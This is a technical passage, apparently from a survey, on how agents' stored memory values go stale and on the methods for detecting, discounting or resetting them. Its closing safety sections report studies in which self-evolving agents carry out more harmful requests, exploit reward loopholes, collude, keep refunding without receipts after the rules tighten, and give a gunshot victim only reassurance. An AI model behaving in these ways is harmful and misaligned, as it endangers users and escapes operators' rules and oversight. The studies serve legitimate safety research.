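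With the same overall budget, this method detected 76% of the changes, compared with 34% when the tests were chosen at random and 60% for the best of the other methods. It detected 20% with two tests before the next task and 48% with four. Detection rates ranged from 99% on a simple hopping robot to 17% on a simulated humanoid. All the experiments assumed that at most one part had changed and that the agent could predict what a fault would look like. An agent with thousands of memory entries has many more entries to check and usually can't predict what a fault would look like.

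An agent could deliberately test a memory entry by using it in a sandbox on a task with a known answer. Suppose an entry has a stored utility of 0.5 but now succeeds 95% of the time. An e-process that bets on this improvement multiplies its wealth by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 after each success, so five successes in a row bring it to 24.8, enough for an alarm at 20. Testing one entry can therefore take as few as five attempts, but testing 1,000 unused entries this way would take at least 5,000. GLOVE's checks would not find an unused entry whose value is outdated, because they begin only after the agent's actions have surprising outcomes.

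### Whether a language model notices by itself

The base model reads each memory entry before acting, so it might recognise an outdated one without any statistical test. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 scenarios about users' everyday lives. In each one, a user mentions a fact and much later says something that makes it outdated without explicitly correcting it. Unrelated conversations in between bring the total length to up to 150,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read).

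In some scenarios, both statements concern the same attribute. A user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others, the change has an indirect effect, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg. Each scenario comes with three questions:

- A direct question asks whether the old fact still holds, for example whether the user still cycles to work.
- A false-premise question assumes that it does, for example by asking for a maintenance plan because the user cycles every day.
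- A practical question mentions neither fact, for example by asking for a commuting plan for the week.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. LightMem and CUPMem are external memory systems that both used GPT-4o-mini, and CUPMem is the researchers' own prototype.

| System | Same attribute: direct | False premise | Practical | Indirect effect: direct | False premise | Practical | Overall |
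|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 30 | 71 | 69 | 14 | 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 | 4 | 39 | 42 | 3.5 | 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 | 2 | 29 | 9 | 2 | 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 | 0 | 11 | 9.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 | 1 | 23.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMem | 91 | 78 | 32 | 89 | 75 | 43 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognised an outdated fact when asked directly, but it accepted most false premises. This matters for agents because an outdated memory, when retrieved, resembles a false premise: it is stated as if it were still true, and nobody asks the model to check it. The models tested date from March 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

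LightMem often failed even when it had found the new information. It retrieved that information for 77.5% of the false-premise questions, yet answered 99% of those questions wrongly. When new information arrived, the system also found the related old memory in 60.5% of cases, but it flagged only 3.3% of those old memories as needing an update.

CUPMem makes this decision when it stores new information. It looks for older memories that the new fact might affect, including indirectly, and marks each one as current, outdated, replaced or uncertain. This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68%, with the largest gains on the direct and false-premise questions. GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem still did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the practical questions, so marking a memory as outdated does not ensure that the model acts on the new information.

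STALE tests facts, however, not utilities. In its tests, the later conversation always contains a clue that the old fact is wrong. When a judge becomes stricter or a server begins to respond differently, a stored utility of 0.9 has no such clue, and the entry's text may still be accurate. The model could discover the change only from the pattern of its rewards.

Two studies of language models in psychological tests come closer to this situation. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained to imitate human choices. Centaur chose repeatedly between two options that gave a reward 80% and 20% of the time, and the two rates swapped after 50 trials. Its shift toward the newly better option was weak on average, and in some runs it did not shift at all.

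*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) used a card-sorting game in which the correct rule changes without notice. Human players made fewer errors from sticking to the old rule than errors of other kinds, while all the language models except DeepSeek made more. A model fitted to their choices indicated that the language models responded more strongly than people to both rewards and failures, so their errors were not simply due to insensitivity to feedback. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and the feedback was in the context, where the models could read it. MemRL gives its base model the text of the retrieved entries but not the history of rewards behind their utilities, so the base model has even less information for detecting a change.

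## Discounting, resetting and limiting the use of old values

An operator who knows that something has changed must still decide what to do with the old values. Many changes give no sign, so an agent also needs a way to reduce its confidence in a value over time. The most precise rules for this come from work on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of K options and sees only that option's reward.

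A standard method for these problems, the upper confidence bound (UCB), picks the option with the highest sum of average reward and a bonus that shrinks as the option is tried more often. In *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, Garivier and Moulines (2008) analysed two versions of UCB for rewards that stay constant between jumps at unknown times.

### Discounts, windows and restarts

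Discounting gives a reward from k rounds ago the weight gamma^k, with gamma slightly below 1. For each option, N is the sum of the weights of its rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the rule is

value = (weighted sum of the option's rewards)/N

bonus = 2 × √(xi × ln(n)/N)

where n is the sum of N over all options and xi is a constant, 0.5 in the experiments.

Each round multiplies all the old weights by gamma, including those of options the agent did not choose. While an option goes unchosen, its value stays the same because its weighted sum and its N shrink by the same factor. But its bonus grows, so the agent eventually tries it again. With gamma at 0.99, the bonus doubles after about 138 rounds without a trial. MemRL's constant step size reduces the weight of an entry's old rewards only when the entry gets a new reward, so a dropped entry never comes back just because time has passed.

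A sliding window uses only the last tau rounds. An option's value is its plain average within the window, and its bonus is √(xi × ln(tau)/N), where N is the number of times the option was tried in the window. As N falls to zero, the bonus grows without limit, so the agent has to try every option at least once per window.

This prevents the lockout in the earlier example, where entry A succeeds 80% of the time and entry B has a stored value of 0.5. With a window of 100 tasks, the agent would use B on about 11 of every 100 tasks. While B succeeds only half the time, the agent loses about three successes per 100 tasks by doing this. If B improves to 0.95, its average will include only rewards from after the improvement within 100 tasks, and the agent switches to it. An agent that chooses at random on 5% of tasks loses less than one success per 100, but it took about 440 tasks to find the same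 improvement.

Forgetting also makes values noisier. With gamma at 0.99, the value of an entry that the agent uses on one task in 50 is effectively an average of about four rewards. If the entry succeeds 30% of the time, its value has a standard deviation of about 0.23.

The third approach is restarting, in which the agent keeps ordinary averages and erases them when a detector raises an alarm. Between alarms, the averages use every reward since the last restart, so they can become more precise than discounted ones. However, a false alarm erases correct values, and after a missed change the averages recover as slowly as any lifetime average. The replacement value also affects how entries are ranked. If an operator reset one MemRL entry to 0, the starting value for new entries, that entry would rank below its rivals on utility. If the operator gave every entry the same value, similarity alone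 would decide the ranking until new rewards arrived.

| Rule | Value of an option the agent does not try | Its exploration bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Constant step size, as in MemRL | Stays the same | None |
| Discounting | Stays the same | Grows every round |
| Sliding window | Disappears after at most tau rounds | Grows, then becomes unlimited |
| Restart after an alarm | Disappears at the alarm | Becomes unlimited at the alarm |

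Garivier and Moulines simulated 10,000 rounds with three options. Two succeeded 50% and 30% of the time throughout. The third succeeded 40% of the time, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when it succeeded 90% of the time. Ordinary UCB found this improvement quickly because it had rarely tried the third option, so that option's bonus was still large. But it took a very long time to stop choosing the option after round 5,000. If it had used the option 1,900 times during the good period, the average would have needed another 7,600 uses to fall from 0.9 to 0.5, and only 5,000 rounds remained.

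Discounting and the sliding window both recovered much sooner. The researchers had chosen the discount factor (0.9975) and the window length (about 1,200 rounds) to suit the length of the run and the number of changes, which a deployed agent would not know. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) notes that windows performed slightly better than discounting. A window requires the agent to store every choice and reward within it, while discounting needs only two running totals per option.

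A bonus can also grow when an outcome is unexpected. In *Q-Learning with Shift-Aware Upper Confidence Bound in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, Bui, Parker and colleagues (2026) divide the usual bonus by an estimate of how likely the latest outcome was, given recent ones. If the outcome is estimated to be a quarter as likely as usual, the bonus is four times as large. This method outperformed ordinary Q-learning with a UCB bonus in several simulated tasks. It would not help if an evaluator became stricter, because the estimate covers how the environment responds but not how much reward it gives. The algorithm also adds the bonus only to the value of the action just taken, so an action the agent has stopped taking gets none.

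### What the regret bounds guarantee

Researchers compare these rules by their dynamic regret, which is the expected reward an agent loses compared with one that always chooses the best option at each moment. In *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) asked how small any method can keep this loss in the worst case.

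Their answer depends on a variation budget V, which limits the total amount of change. For each round, they take the largest change in any option's expected reward, and the sum of these changes over T rounds may not exceed V. A fall from 0.9 to 0.3 uses 0.6 of the budget, whether it happens at once or over 600 rounds. They prove that for any method, the worst-case dynamic regret is at least a constant times

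(K × V)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

When nothing changes, standard methods achieve a worst-case regret of order √T. For T = 10,000 and V = 1, ignoring constants and the number of options, √T is 100 and T^(2/3) is about 464. The worst-case loss per task is therefore almost five times as large when values can change, even though V = 1 allows no more total change over the run than one option going from never succeeding to always succeeding.

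The proof divides the run of T rounds into batches of L rounds. In each batch, one randomly chosen option is better than the others by about 1/√L, which is too little for any method to identify it reliably before the batch ends. The agent loses about √L per batch, or T/√L in total. Each new batch takes about 1/√L from the budget V, so the shortest batches the budget allows are about (T/V)^(2/3) rounds long. For T = 10,000 and V = 1, this gives about 22 batches of 464 rounds, in which the best option is better than the rest by about 0.046.

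Besbes and colleagues almost match this limit with a method that discards everything it has learned at fixed intervals. But if rewards keep changing at the same speed, V grows in proportion to T, and so does the regret. The average loss per task then never approaches zero. Such continual change is probably closer to a deployed agent's situation than a fixed budget is.

Garivier and Moulines count abrupt changes instead of measuring their size. With a fixed number of changes, both discounting and windows have regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. This is lower than T^(2/3) because they assume that the best option is always better than the rest by at least a fixed amount.

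They also prove that a method that performs very well in a constant environment must perform poorly in some changing ones. On a fixed problem, ordinary UCB has regret of order ln T, because it almost stops trying poor options. Any method with regret this low on fixed problems must have regret of at least order T/ln T on some problem with two changes. For T = 10,000, ignoring constants, ln T is about 9 and T/ln T is about 1,086. An agent that rarely tries poor options can therefore miss a change for a long time, and better tuning cannot remove this trade-off.

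#### What the bounds assume

Setting gamma, the window or the restart interval requires knowing T and either V or the number of changes. *Bridging Adversarial and Nonstationary Multi-armed Bandit* (2022) also assumes V is known, and points to other techniques for when it is not. If abrupt changes arrive at a steady rate of r per round, Garivier and Moulines suggest gamma = 1 − √r/4. One change every 1,000 rounds would give a gamma of about 0.992, or an effective memory of about 126 rounds.

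The bounds also assume that the agent chooses one option at a time from a fixed set and sees its reward immediately. MemRL instead puts several entries into the context together and adds a new entry after every attempt. The lower bound is large when there are many options. With K = 1,000, V = 1 and T = 10,000, it is of order 4,642, almost half the largest possible reward. Similarity search reduces the choice to five or ten entries per task, but it divides the 10,000 tasks among many smaller problems, each with less data.

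### Decay toward a baseline

Space-sampled Value Decay, the forgetting method of Störck and colleagues, changes the old value itself. After each ordinary update, the agent samples a situation at random and moves the values of all the actions there toward a baseline b:

Q_new = (1 − eta) × Q_old + eta × b

where eta is the forgetting rate. The idea comes from models of how rodents choose under changing conditions, in which the values of all the actions not taken decay. The method needs no detector, and a value that gets no ordinary updates gradually approaches b.

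To see when this helps, suppose the agent last updated a value tau steps ago and has applied the decay at every step since. Let D be the distance between the baseline and the true value now. Let S be the largest possible error without forgetting, which is the error at the last update plus Delta × tau. The bound is then

error ≤ (1 − w) × D + w × S, where w = (1 − eta)^tau

The bound is a weighted average of D and S, so it is smallest when all the weight is on the smaller of the two. The best eta is therefore 1, which means complete forgetting, if S is larger than D, and 0 if S is smaller.

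For example, suppose an entry's stored value was correct at the last update and its true value moves by up to 0.002 a day. If the baseline is 0.2 away from the true value, the bound is smallest when the agent keeps the old value for up to 100 days without use and then discards it. After 200 days, S is 0.4, and an eta of 0.01 per day would give a bound of 0.23, which is worse than the 0.2 from complete forgetting. But an agent knows neither D nor S, so Störck and colleagues use values of eta between 0 and 1.

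Partial forgetting can also leave a smaller error than the bound allows. If the stored value is 0.8, the baseline 0.4 and the true value 0.6, moving halfway to the baseline removes the error completely. The bound is too high in this case because it adds the two possible errors as if they always had the same sign.

The baseline determines whether decay ends a lockout or makes it worse. Suppose only unused entries decay toward a baseline, with an eta of 0.005 per task. If the baseline is 1, entry B's value rises from 0.5 to above A's 0.8 after 183 tasks, and the agent tries B again. If the baseline is 0, B's value falls and the agent has even less reason to try it.

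#### Results in six changing environments

Störck and colleagues added the decay to DQN and, for tasks with continuous actions, to Soft Actor-Critic, both of which use replay buffers. They compared it with periodic resets of the network's weights and with PPO. The table gives average returns over all of training, in ten runs per environment. Higher returns are better, but they are comparable only within a row.

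| Environment | What changed | Original algorithm | With value decay | With resets | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Force | 98.9 | 394.3 | 213.8 | **475.5** |
| MountainCar | Engine power | −187.3 | −177.3 | −187.3 | **−147.8** |
| InvertedPendulum | Cart mass | 945.0 | **984.1** | 911.0 | 860.1 |
| Lunar lander, discrete | Correct landing pad | −280.6 | 14.3 | 1.8 | **24.1** |
| Lunar lander, continuous | Correct landing pad | −25.7 | **−0.3** | −4.1 | **−0.2** |
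| ChooseBox | Correct box | 0.7 | **1.6** | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Value decay improved on the original algorithm in all six environments. PPO did clearly better than value decay in three environments and about equally well in the continuous lander task. In that task, a method that pulls the network toward its initial weights had the highest return, 1.5. Value decay had the best average rank (2.0, compared with 2.3 for PPO), but the difference was not statistically significant.

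Value decay improved the original algorithm even when the environments did not change, so its gains do not all come from removing stale values. The only exception was ChooseBox, where the two performed equally. In MountainCar, the agent loses 1 point per step, so the baseline of 0 was higher than any true value and encouraged the agent to explore. The researchers also chose eta and the baseline separately for each environment after trying a few settings.

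For neural networks, the method needs a way to sample realistic situations, which is difficult if the agent observes images. An external memory would avoid this problem because the system can go through its list of entries. But nobody has tested the method on stored utilities, and its baseline would need the same care there.

### How far doubt should spread

A failure can also cast doubt on entries that the agent has not used. Suppose an assistant has stored a user's city, commute and allergies, and the user complains that the city is wrong. If the user has moved, the commute is probably wrong too, but the allergies probably aren't. *RegimeCouncil* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding whether such a failure should affect one stored fact or the whole memory.

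RegimeCouncil first measures whether memory helped. It compares the score of an answer that used the stored fact with the score of an answer to the same question without it:

d = score with memory − score without memory

If the model gets a hard question wrong and would also have failed without memory, d = 0, so the error is not attributed to the fact. The system can generate the no-memory answer in the background after feedback arrives, so the user does not have to wait.

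Two simple rules, which Kang and colleagues call advisors, then recommend whether to use the memory for the next question:

- The per-fact adviser looks only at the latest d for the fact in question. It recommends the memory if d was positive, and otherwise recommends leaving it out, including when the fact has no history.
- The store-wide adviser adds up the latest 32 values of d across all facts. It recommends the memory if the sum is positive.

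When its store-wide and per-fact advisers disagree, RegimeCouncil calculates what each would have earned on the latest eight questions with feedback. It follows the store-wide adviser if that adviser would have earned more in total, and the per-fact adviser otherwise. If one adviser is consistently better, the method switches to it within eight decisions plus the feedback delay.

Kang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B on 30 held-out settings, with 33,792 questions in total. Some settings used simulated updates to facts from conversations, and others used real changes in Wikidata and Wikipedia between 2000 and 2023. They removed dates from the prompts so that the text did not show which facts were old.

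On questions where the advisers disagreed, RegimeCouncil was more accurate than the better of the two in all 30 settings, with a median gain of 7.3 percentage points. Across all questions, the gain was smaller, between 2.0 and 2.3 points in the main simulated tests. The better adviser differed between test schedules, so a developer could not have chosen the right one in advance.

However, simpler ways of combining the advisers did almost as well. The table compares them over the 30 settings and in two further tests with 54 facts. In one, groups of facts became outdated together. In the other, facts first changed separately and then all at once.

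| Rule | Accuracy in 30 settings | Harmful uses of old facts | Accuracy when groups change | Accuracy when the pattern changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the adviser that did better recently | 71.7% | 746 | 94.2% | 69.5% |
| Per-fact adviser, or store-wide if undecided | 72.4% | 752 | 66.3% | 69.7% |
| RegimeCouncil | 71.6% | 707 | 94.2% | 68.2% |
| RegimeCouncil, store-wide if per-fact is undecided | 72.3% | 748 | 94.2% | 71.2% |

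The group figures cover only questions on which the advisers disagreed. They show that it helps to be able to overrule a fact's good record, because a fact that helped last week may have become outdated along with its neighbours. But following whichever adviser had recently done best achieved the same 94.2% as RegimeCouncil, so the results do not show that RegimeCouncil's preference for the per-fact adviser is important. That preference mainly led to slightly fewer harmful uses.

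Late feedback was a more serious problem. With 16 facts, the original version scored 5.8 points above the better adviser when feedback arrived after one question, but 1.2 points below it with a delay of eight questions and 24.4 below it with a delay of 96. The version in the last row of the table still scored 6.2 points above the better adviser at the longest delay, because it could use evidence from other facts before feedback arrived.

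#### What would carry over to utilities

RegimeCouncil decides whether to use stored facts, which are either current or outdated. It does not learn how often an entry leads to success. The comparison with a no-memory answer would still be useful for utilities, because the difference in scores estimates the marginal utility of memory. If a new judge adds 0.1 to every score, that difference stays the same. The comparison would also reveal entries that a new base model no longer needs.

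Comparing attempts with and without an entry adds many steps when each attempt is long. Suppose an entry raises the success rate from 50% to 80%. The difference in reward between two independent attempts, one with the entry and one without, has a variance of 0.41, compared with 0.16 for the reward from a single attempt with the entry. The agent would need about 2.6 times as many comparisons as single rewards for the same precision, and each comparison requires two attempts. The agent also cannot use this method for actions that it must not repeat.

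RegimeCouncil has a mode that uses less compute. It leaves out the memory at random on a small share of questions and gives those results more weight to correct for their rarity. If it leaves out the memory 5% of the time, one success without memory counts as 20. The estimate is right on average but extremely noisy. In this mode, its accuracy was 68.9%.

The per-fact adviser would need a longer history to work with utilities. Because it looks only at the latest outcome, it would stop using an entry with an 80% success rate after a single failure that the no-memory attempt avoided. MemRL also retrieves several entries at once, so a comparison with a no-memory attempt would measure the effect of the whole set. Measuring one entry's effect would require an attempt with only that entry removed.

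An operator could also take a middle course between these two extremes and lower confidence in a group of entries. A change in a software library gives reason to doubt the entries that mention it, while a new judge or base model gives reason to doubt every utility. When PEARL misjudges a user's taste, it lowers its confidence in similar answers as well. Applying this kind of grouping to stored utilities is still only a proposal.

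### Forgetting in current agent memories

An agent can discount a few values that govern how it uses its memory, instead of discounting the value of each memory entry. *Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that decides before each task whether the agent will work without memory, read records of past cases, read general guidance, or write new guidance from past cases and use it.

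The controller predicts the reward of each action from a few features, such as how closely the retrieved entries match the task and how often they succeeded. After each task, it multiplies the old evidence for all four actions by 0.98 and adds the new result to the evidence for the action it used. A result from 34 tasks ago therefore counts about half as much as a new one. As with discounted UCB, the prediction for an unused action stays the same but becomes less certain.

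This gives the controller about 50 tasks' worth of evidence at any time. If it used all four actions equally often, each prediction would be based on about 12 tasks. That is little data for a model with up to nine coefficients, but far more than most individual entries in MemRL receive.

To test whether the controller needs to keep learning, Zhao and colleagues stopped its updates halfway through each benchmark while the memory continued to grow. With GPT-5.2, first-attempt success fell by 5.5 points on a conversation benchmark, 3.5 on reasoning, 1.8 on code generation and 0.6 on SWE-bench Verified. Each figure comes from a single run. The test supports continued learning, but it doesn't show whether discounting old values helps, because they didn't include a controller that learns without discounting. The paper's theoretical guarantee covers only the version without discounting in a stationary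 environment. Zhao and colleagues warn that an abrupt change in tasks could make both the memory and the controller outdated.

They also found that using memory on every task can be worse than never using it. When the agent always read both kinds of memory, it solved 48.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on the first attempt, compared with 52.8% without memory. Letting the agent work without memory therefore limits the harm from old entries, even before the agent has identified which of them are wrong.

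Other systems retire entries that do badly. In *Library Drift*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues studied agents whose growing skill libraries become harder to search and bring irrelevant skills into the context. They retired skills based on outcomes, limited the number of active skills and added guidance for writing new ones. Over 100 rounds on 100 hard programming problems, the success rate on held-out problems rose from 0.258 to an average of 0.584 in the later rounds. When the agent retired skills too early, performance fell by 0.019.

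Here, "drift" means a decline caused by the library's own growth. The improvement shows that a smaller, better-tested library can help, but it doesn't show that retiring entries keeps utilities correct when the evaluator or the users change.

### Keeping a record of where each value came from

All these rules lose knowledge that may become useful again. With a gamma of 0.98, a reward from 200 tasks ago has less than 2% of the weight of a new one. If the old regime returns, the agent has to relearn those values. An operator can avoid this by storing old values labelled with the regime that produced them, and leaving them out of the ranking until that regime returns.

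MemRL stores only a single number per entry, so it cannot hold such labels. The table shows a proposed record to keep with each reward, which has not been tested on learned utilities in any of the systems described above.

| Record | Use after a change |
|---|---|
| Date and task | Find values that the agent has not tested recently |
| Evaluator version and raw score | Convert old scores, or rescore old attempts |
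| Base model version | Find values learned with an earlier model |
| User group | Recalculate the average for a new mix of users |
| Versions of the tools and libraries used | Limit doubt to the entries that depend on them |
| Other entries in the context | Find values that a faulty entry may have lowered |

Suppose an entry has seven successes in eight uses under one judge and one success in four uses under its replacement. A plain average over all 12 uses is 0.67, which describes neither period. If each use is recorded with its judge, the operator can see separate rates of 0.88 and 0.25. If the company returns to the first judge, the agent can reuse the 0.88 estimate without new trials.

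The difference between those rates does not prove that the judge caused the fall, because the tasks or users may have changed at the same time. Keeping a separate value for every combination of labels would also leave too little data for each value, since two judges, two models and three user groups make 12 combinations, and entries in MemRL average only a few updates each. It would be more practical to record all the labels but keep one combined value, and separate the rewards only when many entries show the same difference.

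Research on skill libraries provides some support for keeping such records. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, notes that a library preserves what its author considered a correct result when writing it, while tasks, tools and base models continue to change. A skill can therefore stop working even though it remains valid in form. *SkillOps* (2026) gives each skill a structured record and checks the library for problems with usefulness, compatibility, risk and validation. The system solved 79.5% of ALFWorld tasks, 8.8 percentage points more than the best alternative, and maintaining the library required almost no calls to a language model.

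*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test of the idea. Its system, SkillGuard, extracts from each skill's text the assumptions that the skill depends on, such as a package version or the address of an online service, and checks only those against current conditions. It raised no false alarms in 599 cases where nothing relevant had changed, while simple checks without such a list had a false-positive rate of 40%. On known changes, the best version found 76% of the affected skills, and every skill it flagged was affected.

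SkillGuard can work this way because the assumptions are written in the skill's text. A utility of 0.8 has no record of the judge, model or users it came from, so utilities could be checked in a similar way only if the system had recorded these with each reward.

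## Safety risks of acting on values from an earlier regime

A stale value does little harm if the agent only has to retry after a failure. But if a failure loses much more than a success gains, even a small error in a stored value can keep an agent taking an action that does more harm than good.

Suppose an agent pays invoices automatically. Each correct payment saves the company 1 unit, and each wrong one costs it 20. If the agent pays correctly with probability p, the expected gain per payment is

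p − 20 × (1 − p)

This is positive only if p is above 20/21 (about 95.2%). At 98% the company gains 0.58 per payment, and at 90% it loses 1.1.

After 200 payments at a 98% success rate, suppliers change their invoices and the agent's true success rate falls to 90%. If the agent estimates its success rate as a plain average of all past payments, it makes about 106 more payments before the expected estimate falls below the break-even rate of 95.2%. The company gained about 116 units from the first 200 payments and loses about 117 on the next 106.

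With a constant step size, the agent reacts faster but can stop needlessly. If alpha is 0.1, the expected estimate falls below the threshold after 5 payments. But a single failure lowers a correct estimate of 0.98 to 0.88, so the agent would stop at its first failure even if nothing had changed, on average within 50 payments. The agent can continue after one failure only if alpha is below 0.028, and the expected estimate then takes about 15 payments to cross the threshold.

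MemRL has no such threshold, because it always uses the top-ranked entries. If the reward is simply pass or fail, its utilities also don't reflect how much harm a failure does. An entry for paying invoices and an entry for formatting tables can both have a utility of 0.9, which is acceptable for tables but too low for payments, where a mistake can do serious financial harm. An operator could set a separate threshold for each kind of action, or use the actual gains and losses as rewards.

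Most entries have been used too few times to show that a risky action is worth taking. It takes 62 successes without a failure to be 95% confident that the success rate is above 95.2%. The number needed is roughly three times the ratio of loss to gain, so it would be about 6,000 if a wrong payment lost 2,000 units and a correct one gained 1.

### When the rules tighten

An agent may learn a habit while the rules are lax and keep it after the rules tighten. Suppose a support agent is allowed to grant refunds without a receipt, and the entry describing this has a utility of 0.9. If the company then starts to require receipts, the agent may keep granting refunds without them.

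If the evaluator marks every refund without a receipt as a failure, the value falls as it would after any other shift, and the agent breaks the new rule only a few times. If an audit finds the violations a month later, an agent that uses the entry 20 times a day will have broken the rule about 600 times. If the reward is the customer's rating, the value may never fall, because customers like refunds as much as before. The 0.9 then still correctly predicts the rating, but the rating doesn't depend on whether the agent followed the rule.

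Protecting entries with a good record helped Yu and colleagues' agents keep earlier skills, but in this case it would preserve conduct that the company no longer allows.

*CRAFT* (2026) tested a robot agent after an unannounced rule change. When situations from before the change came up again, the agent relied on memories recorded under the old rule. It scored 0.298, slightly below the 0.317 of a simpler memory that looks up similar past cases. When both could ask questions, there was no clear difference between them. In new situations, where neither had outdated memories to reuse, the agent led by 0.167. This suggests reusing old memories removed the agent's advantage, although the paper's diagnostics do not attribute every error after the change to stale memory.

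Operators can also make the unwanted conduct impossible. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), securing the test environment cut the share of runs in which agents exploited a loophole from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success stayed at about 83%. These figures compare two environments and do not show how an agent would behave in the secured one if it remembered exploits that had worked in the less secure one.

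### Harm from correct rewards

"Self-evolving" agents keep improving from their own experience after release. In some safety experiments on these agents, every reward was right for the task that produced it, and the harm came from using that experience on other tasks.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents collect experience only from harmless tasks, on websites or in a simulated household, and then gave them harmful requests. All seven models carried out more of these requests with the experience than without it, on all three benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of requests that five of the models carried out on two of the benchmarks.

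| Model | Web, without experience | Web, with experience | Household, without experience | Household, with experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 | 50.0 | 21.2 | 29.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17.0 | 23.0 | 30.1 | 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 | 61.0 | 24.5 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 77.0 | 15.6 | 21.2 |

In a second test, where the memory kept growing during use, GPT-4o carried out 51% of the harmful web requests, up from the original 37%. When the researchers replaced the retrieved experience with extra instructions of the same length, it carried out 38%, so longer prompts alone do not explain the increase.

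The researchers also read the cases in which experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the retrieved entries had supplied steps for completing a task. In 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the entry had mainly helped the model format its output correctly, so that it could complete a task it had previously failed. Part of the increase therefore reflects greater competence rather than a weaker tendency to refuse.

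This is a change in the mix of tasks. Completing a harmless task deserves a high reward, but experience from harmless tasks contains no examples of when to refuse. In a system like MemRL, such tasks would raise the utility of entries that help the agent finish, and no entry would gain utility from a refusal. Zhang and colleagues present frozen weights as a way to improve an agent without destabilizing its base model. The agents in these experiments also had frozen weights, but they still became less safe.

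*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through the programming problems of SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and summarised the strategies it had used. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the strategies, about a quarter of the requests led to neither a refusal nor working harmful code.

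Agents can also unlearn a useful precaution. In *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), an agent could solve mathematics problems by reasoning alone, with a penalty of 0.2, or with a coding tool, with a penalty of 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 on a simple problem and 5 on a hard one. Using the tool therefore increases the expected net reward only if it raises accuracy by more than 42 percentage points on a simple problem or 10 on a hard one. The agents saw their own choices and rewards from a series of simple problems and then attempted hard ones. Two of the four models had received extra training to use the tool.

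| Model | Tool use on hard problems, at first | After five rounds | Accuracy on hard problems, at first | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

The rewards correctly discouraged the agents from using the tool on simple problems, where it is usually a waste. But the agents also avoided the tool on problems where it would have helped. Extra training did not prevent this, and the two trained versions lost the most accuracy.

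All these agents stored their experience as text, without a utility value that updates after each use. The results show that experience from one set of tasks can make an agent less safe or less careful on another, but not how much a stale utility value adds to the effect.

### Harm from bad rewards

In other experiments, the reward was a poor guide from the start. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a record of past actions and their feedback, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of the cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose an action that matched past success but harmed the user or the company. In one medical case, the agent only reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. Without the record, none of the seven models chose a harmful action of this kind in any case.

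They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until it suddenly collapsed at round 60. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. As with the GPT-4o update, the reward favoured pleasing the user.

Han and colleagues rewarded bad conduct more directly, using a game in which eight agents could gain by colluding if enough of them joined in. Training against collusion reduced it at first, but when only two or four colluders were needed, the agents saw collusion succeed and colluded more over successive rounds.

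The two kinds of harm need different remedies. Discounting old values does not help if customers still give high ratings for unjustified refunds, because the new ratings mislead the agent as much as the old ones did. The agents that learned from harmless tasks already had accurate rewards, so improving the rewards would not have helped them. They needed experience of situations in which acting was wrong.

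Zhao and colleagues tried adding experience from 50 harmful tasks. Records of refusals, alone or mixed with records of completed harmful tasks, largely prevented the rise in unsafe behaviour. But the agents also refused some harmless tasks, so they completed fewer of them.

### Why safety tests expire

An operator who sees 62 correct payments in a row can be 95% confident that the success rate was above 95.2% during the test. If suppliers change their invoices the next day, the test does not measure the new rate. A learning agent can also make a test outdated by changing its own behavior, even when nothing around it changes. In the customer-service simulation, the agent behaved as safely at round 50 as it had at the start, but less safely at round 60.

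Repeated tests can also miss small losses that accumulate. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that a 1% loss of safety compliance per generation would add up to a 40% loss after 50 generations. The paper did not measure this decline, but the calculation shows why an operator should compare each version with the original as well as with the one before.

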